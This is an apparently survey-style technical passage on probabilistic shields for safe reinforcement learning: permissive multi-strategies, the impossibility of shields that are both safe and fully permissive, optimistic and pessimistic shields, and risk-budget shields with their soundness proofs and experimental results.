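The crossing with a limit of 0.11 illustrates this. Suppose that each time the robot arrives at $s_0$, the shield allows both actions with probability 0.34 and only going around otherwise. At $s_1$ it always allows both. The worst the robot can do is to cross whenever possible and then accelerate, which gives a total risk of

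$$0.34\times 0.3+0.66\times 0.01=0.1086 .$$

With penalties of 1, the static penalty is 0.66. The best deterministic table has penalty 1, because it must ban crossing altogether.

With static penalties, a best randomised multi-strategy may not exist. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or leave, and it must eventually leave with probability 1. If the shield disallows staying with some fixed positive probability on each visit, however small, the robot will still have to leave at some point. The penalty can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0, but a shield with penalty 0 would let the robot stay forever.

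Deciding whether a sound multi-strategy with at most a given penalty exists is NP-hard for both deterministic and randomised multi-strategies, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which asks for a set of items whose total value is high enough and total weight low enough. Each disallowed action represents an item, with its penalty as the weight and its contribution to the requirement as the value. For deterministic multi-strategies the problem is in NP, since one can check a guessed table quickly. For randomised ones, Dräger and colleagues show only that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory but possibly in exponential time.

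The integer program can't handle randomised multi-strategies directly, because it would have to multiply two unknowns, the probability of allowing an action and the risk that follows. Dräger and colleagues approximate these strategies by restricting the probabilities to multiples of $1/M$. They prove that two sets of allowed actions per state are enough, but representing the random draw still adds states to the model. With $M=100$, a cloud-computing model grew from 8,841 to 29,447 states.

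### Solving times

Dräger and colleagues tested deterministic multi-strategies on games from several fields, using the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. The table compares the times for finding the best multi-strategy with the time for finding a single policy. The penalties are only meaningful within one model.

| Model | States | Penalty | Single policy | CPLEX | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
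| Sensor network | 1,240 | 2 | 0.05 s | 0.6 s | 1.7 s |
| Investor | 21,593 | 1 | 2.2 s | over 5 min | 209 s |
| Android app | 23,137 | 0.0013 | 0.9 s | 13 s | 48 s |
| Cloud computing | 34,953 | 0.01 | 0.1 s | 25 s | 5 s |
| Energy management | 62,245 | 52 | 5.6 s | 34 s | 19 s |
| Team formation | 96,666 | 0.89 | 0.8 s | 185 s | 4 s |

The energy-management model has the requirement most like a shield's. Users can selfishly ignore a rule that spreads the load on a local power grid, and the multi-strategy had to keep the probability of this at or below 0.1. When Dräger and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.01, the penalty rose from 52 to 186. In the investor model, the multi-strategy had to secure 90% of the highest profit that a single policy can guarantee. The only restriction it needed was that the investor buy shares immediately, after which the investor could act freely.

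An engineer can stop the solver early, because it produces a series of sound multi-strategies with ever lower penalties. Most of the tests with randomised multi-strategies were stopped at a five-minute limit. For the sensor network, the penalty fell from 2 to 0.38 with $M=100$ but only to 1.9 with $M=200$. The finer probabilities allowed by $M=200$ can't make the best solution worse, but the larger program took too long to solve. CPLEX also sometimes reported a multi-strategy as the best when it wasn't, because of numerical errors.

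The number of states is a poor guide to the solving time. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extended the integer program to MDPs in which the engineer knows only a range for each probability. An obstacle-course model with 113,036 states took 3.2 seconds to solve. A vehicle-navigation model took 0.6 seconds with 279 states, 46 seconds with 411 and 2,565 seconds with 567. The obstacle course has only 88 more state-action pairs than states, so the agent rarely has a choice and there is little to solve. The largest vehicle model has 976 more pairs than states, and the choices interact. The table for this vehicle model kept 97% of the actions available in states with a choice, while a single policy keeps 33%.

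### Certificates instead of tables

A newer method, from *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026), avoids the yes-or-no variables. It assigns a number to each state, as in an inductive upper bound. The agent may mix its actions at random in any way that doesn't raise the expected number, and it may use a different mix on each visit to a state.

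For the crossing with a limit of 0.11, one such *certificate* has the value 0.11 at $s_0$ and 0.199 at $v$ and $s_1$. The robot must then brake at $s_1$, since $0.1+0.9\times 0.11=0.199$, but it may cross with a probability of up to about 0.53 each time it is at $s_0$. If the values at $v$ and $s_1$ are 0.3 instead, the robot can choose freely at $s_1$ but may cross at $s_0$ with a probability of only up to about 0.34. Allowing more choice in one state therefore restricts choice in another. A shield can enforce such a limit only if it has access to the agent's action probabilities or controls them, because a single proposal to cross doesn't reveal them.

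The method starts from one policy that meets the requirement. It then uses linear programming, which takes polynomial time, to find a certificate, a set of numbers that leaves the agent as much freedom as possible around that policy. This is a heuristic, so a different starting policy might give a more permissive certificate. Baier and colleagues tested models with up to 34,645 states. For the largest model with a recurring task, which had 30,003 states, the computation took about 67 seconds, not counting the time to find the starting policy.

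They also tested this freedom on a robot that had to cross a grid with puddles and then maintain a machine repeatedly, with a guaranteed success probability of about 0.86. At each step, sensors reported how much wear each movement would cause, information the model didn't include. By choosing the mix of movements with the least wear that the certificate allowed, the robot reduced its total wear by 40% compared with the starting policy, under the same guarantee. Recurring tasks like this one need additional rules about which actions the robot must keep taking. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) had provided such rules for success with probability 1 or with any positive probability, but not for required probabilities in between.

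### When a fixed table is the better choice

A deterministic multi-strategy suits a system that needs a guarantee on total risk but can't keep track of its history. At each step the shield only looks up the current state, as a threshold shield does. The guarantee applies to runs that start in $s_0$, so if the robot may restart in other states, the constraints have to include those states too.

A set of allowed actions that is safe as a whole takes longer to compute and restricts the agent more, which can exclude its best policy. Junges and colleagues measured this loss with a robot that had to cross a grid while staying in radio contact, without knowing in advance how much energy its actions would use. The robot learned the policy that used the least energy within one safe set, and the program then computed another set that excluded this policy. The best safe policy overall had an expected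 energy use of 54.5. The best policy in the first set used 113.3, and after three sets the robot had reached 57.3. In another test, with a janitor moving randomly through a grid of 625 states, the first set already contained an optimal policy, but computing that set took 813 seconds.

A limit of 0.11 rules out crossing, even though a robot that crosses once, brakes if necessary and then goes around has a total risk of only 0.109. The table can't permit this because it allows the same actions on the first visit to $s_0$ as on the second. If the engineer adds a variable that records whether the robot has already crossed, the same integer program will allow the first crossing. But this enlarges the model and adds decisions to the integer program, so it may be more practical to have the shield record how much risk the agent has taken.

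## Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that a probabilistic shield cannot, in general, provide both guarantees of the classical shield, even if it keeps a record of the whole run. They also worked out how close a shield can get to providing both.

### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

At every step in this framework, the agent makes a *choice*, which is a probability distribution over the available actions. The shield receives this choice along with the history of the run, including the agent's earlier choices, and either passes the choice on or replaces it. The framework also covers agents that don't randomise, since a choice can put all its weight on one action. The history doesn't include what the agent would have done in states that the run didn't reach.

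Call a policy safe if its total risk is at most $p$. The two guarantees are then:

- *Strong safety*: whatever policy the agent has, the policy that results from shielding it is safe.
- *Strong permissiveness*: the shield never alters a safe policy.

A classical shield is both safe and fully permissive when $p=0$, but for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP for which no shield is both.

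### The five-state example

Suppose a fair coin flip sends a robot to loading bay A or B. In either bay it can stop, which is harmless, or drive on, which always ends in a crash. The five states are the start, the two bays, the crash and the harmless ending. The limit on total risk is 0.5.

| In bay A | In bay B | Total risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| drive on | stop | 0.5 | yes |
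| stop | drive on | 0.5 | yes |
| drive on | drive on | 1 | no |

If a robot's policy is to drive on in both bays, a shield with strong safety has to alter that policy in at least one bay. If the shield alters it in bay A, it must also alter the choice of a robot that drives on in A but stops in B, even though this second policy is safe. This is because the two robots have the same history and make the same proposal when the coin sends them to A. Likewise, if the shield intervenes only in B, it alters the safe policy that stops in A and drives on in B.

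More memory doesn't help, because the two histories are identical. The argument also doesn't depend on the limit being 0.5. For a limit of 0.05, let the start lead to each bay with probability 0.025, directly to a crash with probability 0.025, and otherwise to the harmless ending. A robot that drives on in one bay then has a total risk of exactly 0.05, and one that drives on in both has a total risk of 0.075.

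### Branches that the shield never observes

Whether a policy is safe depends on everything it would do, averaged over chance. In any one run, the shield observes a single branch.

Könighofer and colleagues had described a related dilemma six months earlier, with the agent that makes four decisions and may take the risky action only once. In that example, the two guarantees are still compatible for an agent that doesn't randomise. All the runs that haven't failed yet have the same history, so a shield only needs to count risky actions, allowing the first and blocking the rest. The guarantees can conflict only if a run can split into several branches where the agent still has decisions to make. An agent that randomises creates such branches itself.

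The theorem carries over to stochastic games, because an MDP is a stochastic game in which the adversary has no moves. The conflict comes from chance rather than from the adversary, because the risks of different branches add up only when chance chooses between them. If an adversary, rather than a coin, chose the loading bay, the robot would have to meet the limit in each bay separately, and the shield could check each bay on its own. At the crossing, at most one random outcome of each move lets the run continue, so for a robot that doesn't randomise, a shield with memory can satisfy both guarantees even against the worst-case vehicle.

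The underlying difficulty predates shielding. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Haviv published in 1996. With probability 0.5, a process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a decision, where the more profitable action leads to a region with 10% bad time. The expected share of bad time must not exceed 12.5%. A process that started at the decision could take the profitable action, but one that started earlier can't, because its expected share would be 15%. The right action thus depends on a region that the process can no longer enter. Someone planning the whole policy can calculate this share, but a shield has to judge one branch without knowing the rest of the policy.

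Chong and colleagues also show why limiting an average can be questionable. In another example, a person must keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%, and may win a lottery. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan is to squander the winnings, because winning is so rare that what happens afterwards barely affects the average. Similarly, a robot with a total-risk limit of 0.05 could crash on purpose in a situation that arises in 4% of runs, provided it took no other risks. A strongly permissive shield would have to allow this, so losing some of that permissiveness is not entirely bad.

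A shield can avoid the impossibility if the agent supplies the missing information. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that its shield is both sound and optimal, but the agent must also divide the remaining risk among the possible next states. This idea builds on *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In the loading-bay example, the robot would have to declare before the coin toss how much risk it reserved for each bay.

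### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Without such a declaration, a shield has to assume something about the branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes that the agent plays as safely as possible on those branches, and a *pessimistic shield*, which assumes that it plays as dangerously as possible.

Let $d_k$ be the agent's choice at step $k$, and $r(s,d)$ the average of the action risks in $s$ when the agent picks actions according to $d$. Let $R(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ under any policy, and $R(s,d)$ the same after choice $d$. Finally, $w_k$ is the probability that a run with these choices follows the observed path up to step $k$. The optimistic shield passes the choice at step $t$ if the *incurred risk* is within an allowance:

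$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} w_k\,\bigl(r(s_k,d_k)-r(s_k)\bigr)\;\le\; p-r(s_0).$$

The pessimistic shield passes it if the *incurred safety* has reached a required amount:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} w_k\,\bigl(R(s_k)-R(s_k,d_k)\bigr)\;\ge\; R(s_0)-p.$$

Incurred risk measures how much more dangerously the agent has played than it had to, and incurred safety measures how much more safely it has played than it might have. If the condition fails, either shield restricts the agent to the safest actions in the current state. Each shield needs to store only a running total.

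In the paper's worked example, an agent passes through three stages with a limit of 0.2. At each of the first two stages, it picks either a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1, or a harmless one. The third stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The lowest possible risk is 0.1 at every stage, while the highest is 0.271 at the first stage and 0.19 at the second. Suppose the agent proposes to choose each action with probability 0.5 at the first stage.

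The risky action has risk $0.1+0.9\times 0.1=0.19$, and the harmless one has risk 0.1. The incurred risk is

$$0.5\times 0.19+0.5\times 0.1-0.1=0.045,$$

and the allowance is $0.2-0.1=0.1$, so the optimistic shield passes the coin toss. The incurred safety is

$$0.271-(0.5\times 0.271+0.5\times 0.19)=0.0405,$$

which is less than the required $0.271-0.2=0.071$. The pessimistic shield therefore makes the agent take the harmless action. That action yields an incurred safety of 0.081, which is enough for the rest of the run. The agent may then do as it likes at the second stage, since its total risk can no longer exceed 0.19.

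Continuing the example shows what can go wrong under the optimistic shield. Suppose that after the coin toss, the agent always takes the risky action at the second stage. If the coin chose the risky action first, the incurred risk rises by $0.45\times 0.09$ to 0.0855. If it chose the harmless one, the incurred risk rises by $0.5\times 0.09$ to 0.09. Both are within the allowance of 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. But the total risk is

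$$0.1+0.045+0.0405+0.045=0.2305,$$

which is above the limit. Each branch stays within the allowance only because the calculation assumes that the other one is harmless.

The optimistic shield has strong permissiveness because the incurred risk along a path is only part of the extra risk that the policy takes overall, so a safe policy never exceeds the allowance. The pessimistic shield has strong safety because the agent can take only the safest actions until the incurred safety reaches the required amount. After that, even the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else keeps the total risk within the limit.

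Each shield also keeps a weakened form of the guarantee it gives up:

- *Weak safety*, for the optimistic shield: the choices carried out along the observed path are always consistent with some safe policy.
- *Weak permissiveness*, for the pessimistic shield: it alters a choice only if the agent's behaviour so far, including that choice, is consistent with some unsafe policy.

Threshold shields can lack even these. Suppose the agent makes a single decision between two actions, the limit on risk is 0.1, and the shield uses Jansen and colleagues' rule with $\delta=0.5$. If the risks are 0.1 and 0.2, the rule allows both actions, although no safe policy takes the second. If the risks are 0 and 0.1, every policy is safe, but the rule blocks the second action.

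The crossing becomes an MDP if the vehicle always advances. With a limit of 0.11, the optimistic allowance is 0.1. Crossing once uses 0.099 of this allowance, and braking uses none. A second crossing would add $0.9\times 0.099\approx 0.089$ and exceed the allowance, so the optimistic shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield already blocks the first crossing, because the robot might keep crossing and braking forever. It would accept a robot that crosses with a probability of at most about 0.1 and otherwise goes around.

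"Optimistic" has another meaning in work on unknown probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues use it for a shield that assumes the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. This meaning is unrelated to unobserved branches.

### Saturated shields

In the loading-bay example, the pessimistic shield never lets the robot drive on. This is stricter than necessary, because a safe shield could allow driving on in bay A and forbid it in bay B. Heck and colleagues call a shield with strong safety *saturated* if no other such shield allows all the same policies and at least one more.

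There are usually many saturated shields. For every number $q$ from 0 to 1, the robot's shield could let it drive on with probability up to $q$ in bay A and up to $1-q$ in bay B. The highest total risk is then

$$0.5\,q+0.5\,(1-q)=0.5 .$$

Each value of $q$ gives a different saturated shield, and none of these shields allows everything that another allows. Choosing a multi-strategy also requires choosing between safe sets that can't be combined.

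Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that the agent can meet. They also show that the optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield would allow it, and that the pessimistic shield allows only choices that every saturated shield would allow. They conjecture that the pessimistic shield allows all such choices.

The existence proof doesn't provide a practical way to build a saturated shield. It also doesn't determine which one to use, because that depends on the agent's task. For example, a shield that reserves all the risk for bay B is useless to a robot that has work in bay A.

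### Building a shield from logged episodes

Heck and colleagues use the agent's behaviour to decide which choices the shield allows. Their *offline* construction takes a log of histories, each paired with the choice the agent proposed at that point. It starts from a shield that allows only the safest actions and tries to add the logged choices one at a time.

To test a choice, the program adds it to the shield together with the earlier choices leading to it. It then calculates the highest total risk of any policy the enlarged shield allows. The calculation starts at the ends of the stored histories, where the agent has to play as safely as possible from then on, and works back to the start, taking the riskiest allowed choice at each point. If the result is at most $p$, the program keeps the addition. Otherwise, it discards the addition and moves on to the next logged choice.

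If the log comes from the robot that drives on in both bays and bay A appears first, the program allows driving on in bay A because the highest total risk is then 0.5. It rejects driving on in bay B because adding that would raise the risk to 1. If bay B appears first, the program allows driving on in bay B and rejects it in bay A.

The finished shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield for all the choices it has tested. But the agent's early choices in the log can use up the allowed risk before the program reaches more useful ones. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early choices with another shield.

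The *online* construction needs no log. In the first episode, the shield allows only the safest actions. After each episode, the program tests the choices the agent proposed and adds those that pass to the shield's allowed choices. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice when the agent first proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode on. The shield stays fixed within an episode, so the limit on total risk holds for each episode.

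The test runs at the end of the episode because running it when the agent makes its proposal would break the guarantee. Suppose the coin sends the robot to bay A and it proposes to drive on. The program calculates that a shield allowing this has a total risk of 0.5, so it accepts the choice, and the robot crashes. If the coin had sent the robot to bay B, the program would have accepted driving on there by the same calculation. Each shield the program could produce is safe, but the coin determines which one it uses, so the robot crashes with probability 1.

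Heck and colleagues also build *memoryless* shields, whose decisions depend only on the current state. Adding a choice in a state then allows it on every visit to that state, whatever happened before. This makes additions riskier but also lets the shield apply the choices it has accepted to histories that aren't in the log.

### Comparison with threshold shields

The experiments used four models, each of which has a policy with no risk. In a corridor with 15 states, an agent has to avoid a pit on slippery ground. A power-management model with 797 states rewards serving requests before a battery runs out. Two drone-delivery models have 1,859 and about 87,000 states. In each model, Heck and colleagues tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They tested each agent with three limits, which made 36 combinations.

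The threshold shield, which limited the risk each action could add, exceeded the limit on total risk in 12 of the 36 combinations. The table shows some of the results. Each shield's cells give the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Model and agent | Limit | No shield | Classical | Threshold | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
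| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0 / 2% |
| Power, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.050 / 85% | 0.044 / 84% |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.200 / 66% | 0.054 / 24% |
| Small drone, random | 0.01 | 0.962 | 0 / 72% | 0.052 / 84% | 0 / 72% | 0 / 72% |
| Small drone, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 0 / 55% | 0.014 / 100% | 0.011 / 86% | 0.001 / 64% |
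| Large drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.200 / 74% | 0 / 16% |

The threshold shield often behaved like either a classical shield or no shield at all. In the corridor, the greedy agent exceeded the risk limit of 0.1 only slightly, but the threshold shield blocked 98% of its actions. In the power-management model, it blocked almost nothing. In both cases, the offline shield could use almost exactly the permitted risk.

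The threshold shield allowed more while staying within the limit in a few combinations, such as the greedy agent in the large drone model. The shield doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit, so an engineer could find out only by testing the particular agent.

The timid agent in the small drone model had a failure probability of 0.014, far below the limit of 0.2, yet the offline shield blocked about 14% of its actions. Most of the blocked actions must come from histories that never occurred in the million-step log, because a safe agent's logged choices all belong to one safe policy and so pass the test. The impossibility theorem doesn't explain these blocks, but it matters when the agent changes, because a shield built around one safe policy may have no allowable risk left for another. Heck and colleagues tested only agents with fixed policies, so the experiments don't show how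 much this would hamper an agent that is still learning.

Missing histories are an even greater problem with random agents, which rarely repeat a history. In the small drone model with a limit of 0.2, the offline shield allowed 72% of the random agent's actions, no more than the classical shield did. The memoryless shield allowed 81%, with a failure probability of 0.027. For greedy agents in the drone models, the history-dependent shield was much more permissive.

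The online shield usually came close to the offline one. For example, with the greedy agent in the small drone model, the online shield allowed 54% of actions at a limit of 0.2, while the offline shield allowed 66%. The pessimistic shield was rarely more permissive than the classical shield. The optimistic shield reduced the random agent's failure probability in the corridor only from 0.733 to 0.731, even at a limit of 0.05.

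Heck and colleagues used model checking to get the figures for the threshold, offline and memoryless shields, but had to simulate 50-step episodes for the optimistic and online ones. This difference probably explains why, in the power-management model with the greedy agent, the failure probability was about 0.165 for the optimistic shield and 0.479 for the threshold shield, even though both allowed practically every action. The online shield's low failure probabilities in that model may also be partly due to the short episodes.

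The constructed shields run more slowly than a table lookup because they solve a small linear program to check whether a proposal is a mixture of choices they have already accepted. Such a mixture is also safe. The next table gives the speed and additional memory for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2, on one processor core. The speeds include the time spent simulating the environment.

| Model | Threshold | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
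|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2,200 per s, 2 MB | 1,800 per s, 72 MB | 2,100 per s, 40 MB | 1,800 per s, 42 MB |
| Power | 3,000 per s, 1 MB | 1,600 per s, 362 MB | 2,300 per s, 391 MB | 2,500 per s, 27 MB |
| Small drone | 2,600 per s, 2 MB | 700 per s, 432 MB | 1,600 per s, 229 MB | 1,200 per s, 194 MB |
| Large drone | 2,200 per s, 14 MB | 900 per s, 99 MB | 1,800 per s, 126 MB | 1,600 per s, 117 MB |

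Memory use depends more on how many different histories the agent produces than on the size of the model, so the large drone model needed less memory than the small one. Long episodes slow the online construction the most. In the small drone model, the construction's speed fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes, which is still fast enough for a robot that decides a few times per second. But a robot on an eight-hour shift would make thousands of decisions in a single episode, and the shield would have to store and test histories of that length.

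## Shields that carry a risk budget

A shield can limit the total risk of a run without storing the run's whole history. It only needs to store the *risk budget*, which is the probability of failure still allowed for the rest of the run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes such a shield for MDPs with known probabilities. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended it to *robust MDPs*, in which an adversary picks each transition distribution from a given set.

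Some earlier methods for safe learning also added a safety allowance to the state, but they changed it only when a cost occurred. This works for fuel but not for crashes, because a robot that takes a 10% risk of crashing and survives has incurred no cost, so its allowance stays the same. A risk budget has to account for the risk taken, even if no crash follows.

### The budget inequality

A run starts in $s_0$ with the budget $p$, the limit on total risk. Suppose the robot is in state $s$ with budget $b$. It proposes a probability $d(a)$ for each action $a$, and for each action it also assigns a budget $b_a(s')$ to every state $s'$ that could come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

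$$\sum_a d(a)\,\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\,\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,b_a(s')\;\le\; b \qquad\text{and}\qquad u(s')\le b_a(s')\le 1 .$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of distributions the adversary can choose from after action $a$, and $u$ is an inductive upper bound on the state risks. If the run moves to $s'$ after action $a$, the shield stores $b_a(s')$ as the new budget.

The first condition keeps the worst-case expected next budget from exceeding the current one. The agent can shift risk between possible futures, but it can't increase the total. The second condition gives every state a budget at least as large as its value under $u$, and an unsafe state always gets 1.

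In an MDP, each set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains a single distribution, so the maximum is unnecessary. The 2025 version also uses the same assignment for every action, while in the 2026 version the assignment can depend on the action.

The agent can always find an acceptable proposal. Since $u$ is an inductive upper bound, $s$ has an action for which the expected value of $u$ at the next state is at most $u(s)$, whatever the adversary does. The agent can propose that action and assign each successor $s'$ a budget of $u(s')$. This fits the current budget $b$, because $b$ is never below $u(s)$.

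### Why the total risk stays within the initial budget

Let $B_t$ be the budget after $t$ moves. Whatever has happened so far, and whichever distribution the adversary picks, the inequality gives

$$\mathbb E[\,B_{t+1}\mid \text{history up to } t\,]\;\le\; B_t .$$

The expected budget over all histories never rises above its initial value, so $\mathbb E[B_t]\le p$ for every $t$. We keep a crashed run in the crash state, where its budget is 1. Budgets are never negative, so the probability of a crash within $t$ moves is at most $\mathbb E[B_t]$, and therefore at most $p$. This holds for every $t$, so the total risk is at most $p$.

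Mathematicians call a sequence like $B_t$ a supermartingale. The same argument applies to a shield that gives each state a fixed number $u(s)$, whereas a budget can differ between visits to the same state.

The proof doesn't assume that the robot assigns budgets sensibly. If the robot gives too little to a state where it would otherwise take risks, the shield restricts it there. If it gives a state a budget of 1, it may do anything there, including crash on purpose, but it must leave less budget for its other possible futures.

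### Games as robust MDPs

In the game at the crossing, the other vehicle has its own state, $v$, in which it decides whether to yield or advance. A robust MDP needs no such state. The adversary sees the history and the agent's action, then picks a distribution from $\mathcal P(s,a)$. If the adversary in a game answers each action by choosing among finitely many distributions, these distributions can simply form the set:

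| State and action | Distributions in the set |
|---|---|
| $s_0$, go around | crash 0.01, goal 0.99 |
| $s_0$, cross | if the vehicle yields: crash 0.02, goal 0.98; if it advances: $s_1$ with certainty |
| $s_1$, brake | crash 0.1, $s_0$ 0.9 |
| $s_1$, accelerate | crash 0.3, goal 0.7 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't make this translation, and they name shielding for stochastic games as future work. But the translation follows from their definitions, which allow any set of distributions, including a finite one. A deterministic strategy in the game picks one distribution after every history and action, as an adversary does in a robust MDP. Each run therefore has the same probability in both models. If the strategy randomises, the expected next budget is an average over the distributions in the set, so it can't exceed the maximum in the inequality.

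Other finite turn-based games fit too, such as those where the adversary moves several times in a row. The encoding keeps the adversary's states, gives the agent a single dummy action in each, and puts one distribution in the set for each of the adversary's moves. In the agent's states, every set contains just one distribution.

The theorems assume that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. A limit on the adversary, such as two advances per run, therefore has to be tracked by a counter in the state.

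Random outcomes only need to meet the budget on average, weighted by their probabilities, while the maximum in the inequality means that each of the adversary's options must meet it separately. Suppose the budget is 0.5. If a fair coin chooses between loading bays A and B, the robot can assign a budget of 1 to bay A only if it assigns 0 to bay B. If an adversary chooses, the robot can assign at most 0.5 to each bay.

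### The crossing with a budget of 0.11

The true risks are 0.01 at $s_0$ and 0.109 at $s_1$, and the shield can use them as $u$. Suppose the robot proposes to cross with probability 1 and assigns a budget of 0.11 to $s_1$ and 0 to the goal. The expected next budget is 0.02 if the vehicle yields, and the next budget is 0.11 if it advances. Both are within the current budget, so the shield accepts the proposal.

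If the vehicle advances, the robot is at $s_1$ with a budget of 0.11. It proposes to brake, which requires

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times b_{\text{brake}}(s_0)\;\le\;0.11, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_{\text{brake}}(s_0)\;\le\;\frac{0.01}{0.9}\approx 0.0111 .$$

If the braking succeeds, the remaining risk budget at $s_0$ is at most 0.0111. Crossing again with probability 1 would require a budget of 0.109. If the robot crosses with probability $x$ and otherwise goes around, $x$ must satisfy $0.109\,x+0.01\,(1-x)\le 0.0111$, which limits it to about 0.011.

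| Moment | Budget | Allowed with certainty | Allowed only with a small probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time at $s_0$ | 0.11 | go around, cross | none |
| At $s_1$ after the advance | 0.11 | brake | accelerate, up to about 0.005 |
| Back at $s_0$ | 0.0111 | go around | cross, up to about 0.011 |

If that small chance comes up and the robot crosses a second time, its risk budget is only 0.109 at $s_1$ and, after braking, 0.01 at $s_0$. From then on it can only go around.

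A threshold shield set to 0.11 lets the robot keep crossing and braking until it crashes. The budget shield keeps the probability of a crash at or below 0.11 however long the run lasts.

The budget falls from 0.11 to 0.0111 even though the robot has not crashed. If the vehicle advances, 10% of the runs in which the robot crosses and brakes end in a crash. These crashes use 0.1 of the 0.11, which leaves 0.01 for the other 90% of runs, so the budget in those runs is 0.01/0.9 ≈ 0.0111.

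The robot can also cross with probability 0.53 on every visit to $s_0$, as in the first certificate for the crossing. Its budget then returns to 0.11 after each successful braking. The same shield therefore allows both this policy and one that crosses once with certainty.

The robot is limited to one certain crossing only because the vehicle is an adversary. If the vehicle advanced with probability 0.5, the robot could assign 0.2 to $s_1$, since $0.5\times 0.02+0.5\times 0.2=0.11$. After braking, the robot would have 0.111 left, slightly more than it started with. It could cross every time it reached $s_0$, with a total risk of about 0.109.

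### Soundness, realizability and near-optimality

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, in that it keeps total risk within the limit whatever the adversary does. They also prove that it is *realizable*, meaning that an agent that has followed the rules so far can always continue to do so. Both theorems require an inductive upper bound with $u(s_0)\le p$. If the true risk at $s_0$ exceeds $p$, no such bound exists and no policy is safe.

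The real system may have infinitely many states, as long as a finite *safety abstraction* describes it. The abstraction groups states, and all the states in a group must have the same safety labels and available actions. Each action must also give the same set of distributions over the groups from every state in a group. For the delivery robot, an abstraction could leave out the parcel's destination.

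The theorems also cover safety requirements that depend on the order of events. In one of the paper's test worlds, an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step. A small automaton tracks the agent's progress through this sequence, and the automaton's state becomes part of the model's state.

The near-optimality theorem concerns how much the shield costs a safe agent. Let $\delta$ be the largest amount by which $u$ exceeds the true risk in any state, and let

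$$\varepsilon=\frac{\delta}{\delta+p-u(s_0)} .$$

For every safe policy, the shield allows some policy that produces the same runs except with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the adversary does. If the total reward of a run always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the allowed policy's expected reward is therefore at most $2B\varepsilon$ lower than the safe policy's. If rewards of size at most $Z$ per step are discounted by a factor $\gamma<1$, the loss is at most $2Z\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With exact risks, $\delta$ is 0 and there is no loss in expected reward.

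The proof builds the allowed policy from a single random choice at the start. With probability $\varepsilon$, the agent plays as safely as $u$ allows for the whole run. Otherwise it imitates the original policy and gives each successor a budget equal to the risk of continuing with that policy, plus $\delta$ to cover the error in $u$. The expected next budget is at most $(1-\varepsilon)(p+\delta)+\varepsilon\,u(s_0)$, which equals $p$.

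The theorem requires $u(s_0)<p$, and its bound is weak when $u(s_0)$ is close to $p$. Suppose the crossing's upper bounds are up to 0.001 too high and $u(s_0)=0.011$. Then $\varepsilon$ is $0.001/0.1=0.01$ for a limit of $p=0.11$, but about 0.91 for $p=0.0111$, where the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

The second condition is that each possible sequence of groups and actions determines the sequence of real states behind it. Otherwise, the shield can block a safe policy that relies on information the abstraction leaves out.

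Suppose a fair draw decides whether the robot's parcel is urgent, and the abstraction ignores urgency because it doesn't affect collisions. A robot that crosses once for an urgent parcel and otherwise goes around stays within a risk limit of 0.06, since its total risk is $0.5\times 0.109+0.5\times 0.01=0.0595$. In the full model, the robot could assign a budget of 0.109 to the urgent case and 0.011 to the other before the draw. In the abstraction, the two cases are one state with one budget of at most 0.06, so a robot with an urgent parcel may cross with probability only about 0.5.

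In the paper's Pacman experiment, the abstraction ignores the coins, but the condition still holds because Pacman's route determines which coins are left. The condition fails in a media-streaming test, where the abstraction ignores a data buffer that fills and empties at random. The shield is still sound there, but the near-optimality theorem doesn't apply.

For MDPs with known probabilities, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* had already proved similar results. With exact risks, the best policy under the shield achieves the highest discounted reward of all safe policies, and it depends only on the current state and budget. With upper bounds instead of exact risks, the best shielded policy's reward approaches this optimum as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a total risk strictly below $p$. Without the budget, the best safe policy may depend on the history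 as well as the current state, because the reward is discounted and the risk isn't.

### Why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply

The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues applies to shields that have no information about what the agent would do on branches the run hasn't reached. The budget assignment supplies this information.

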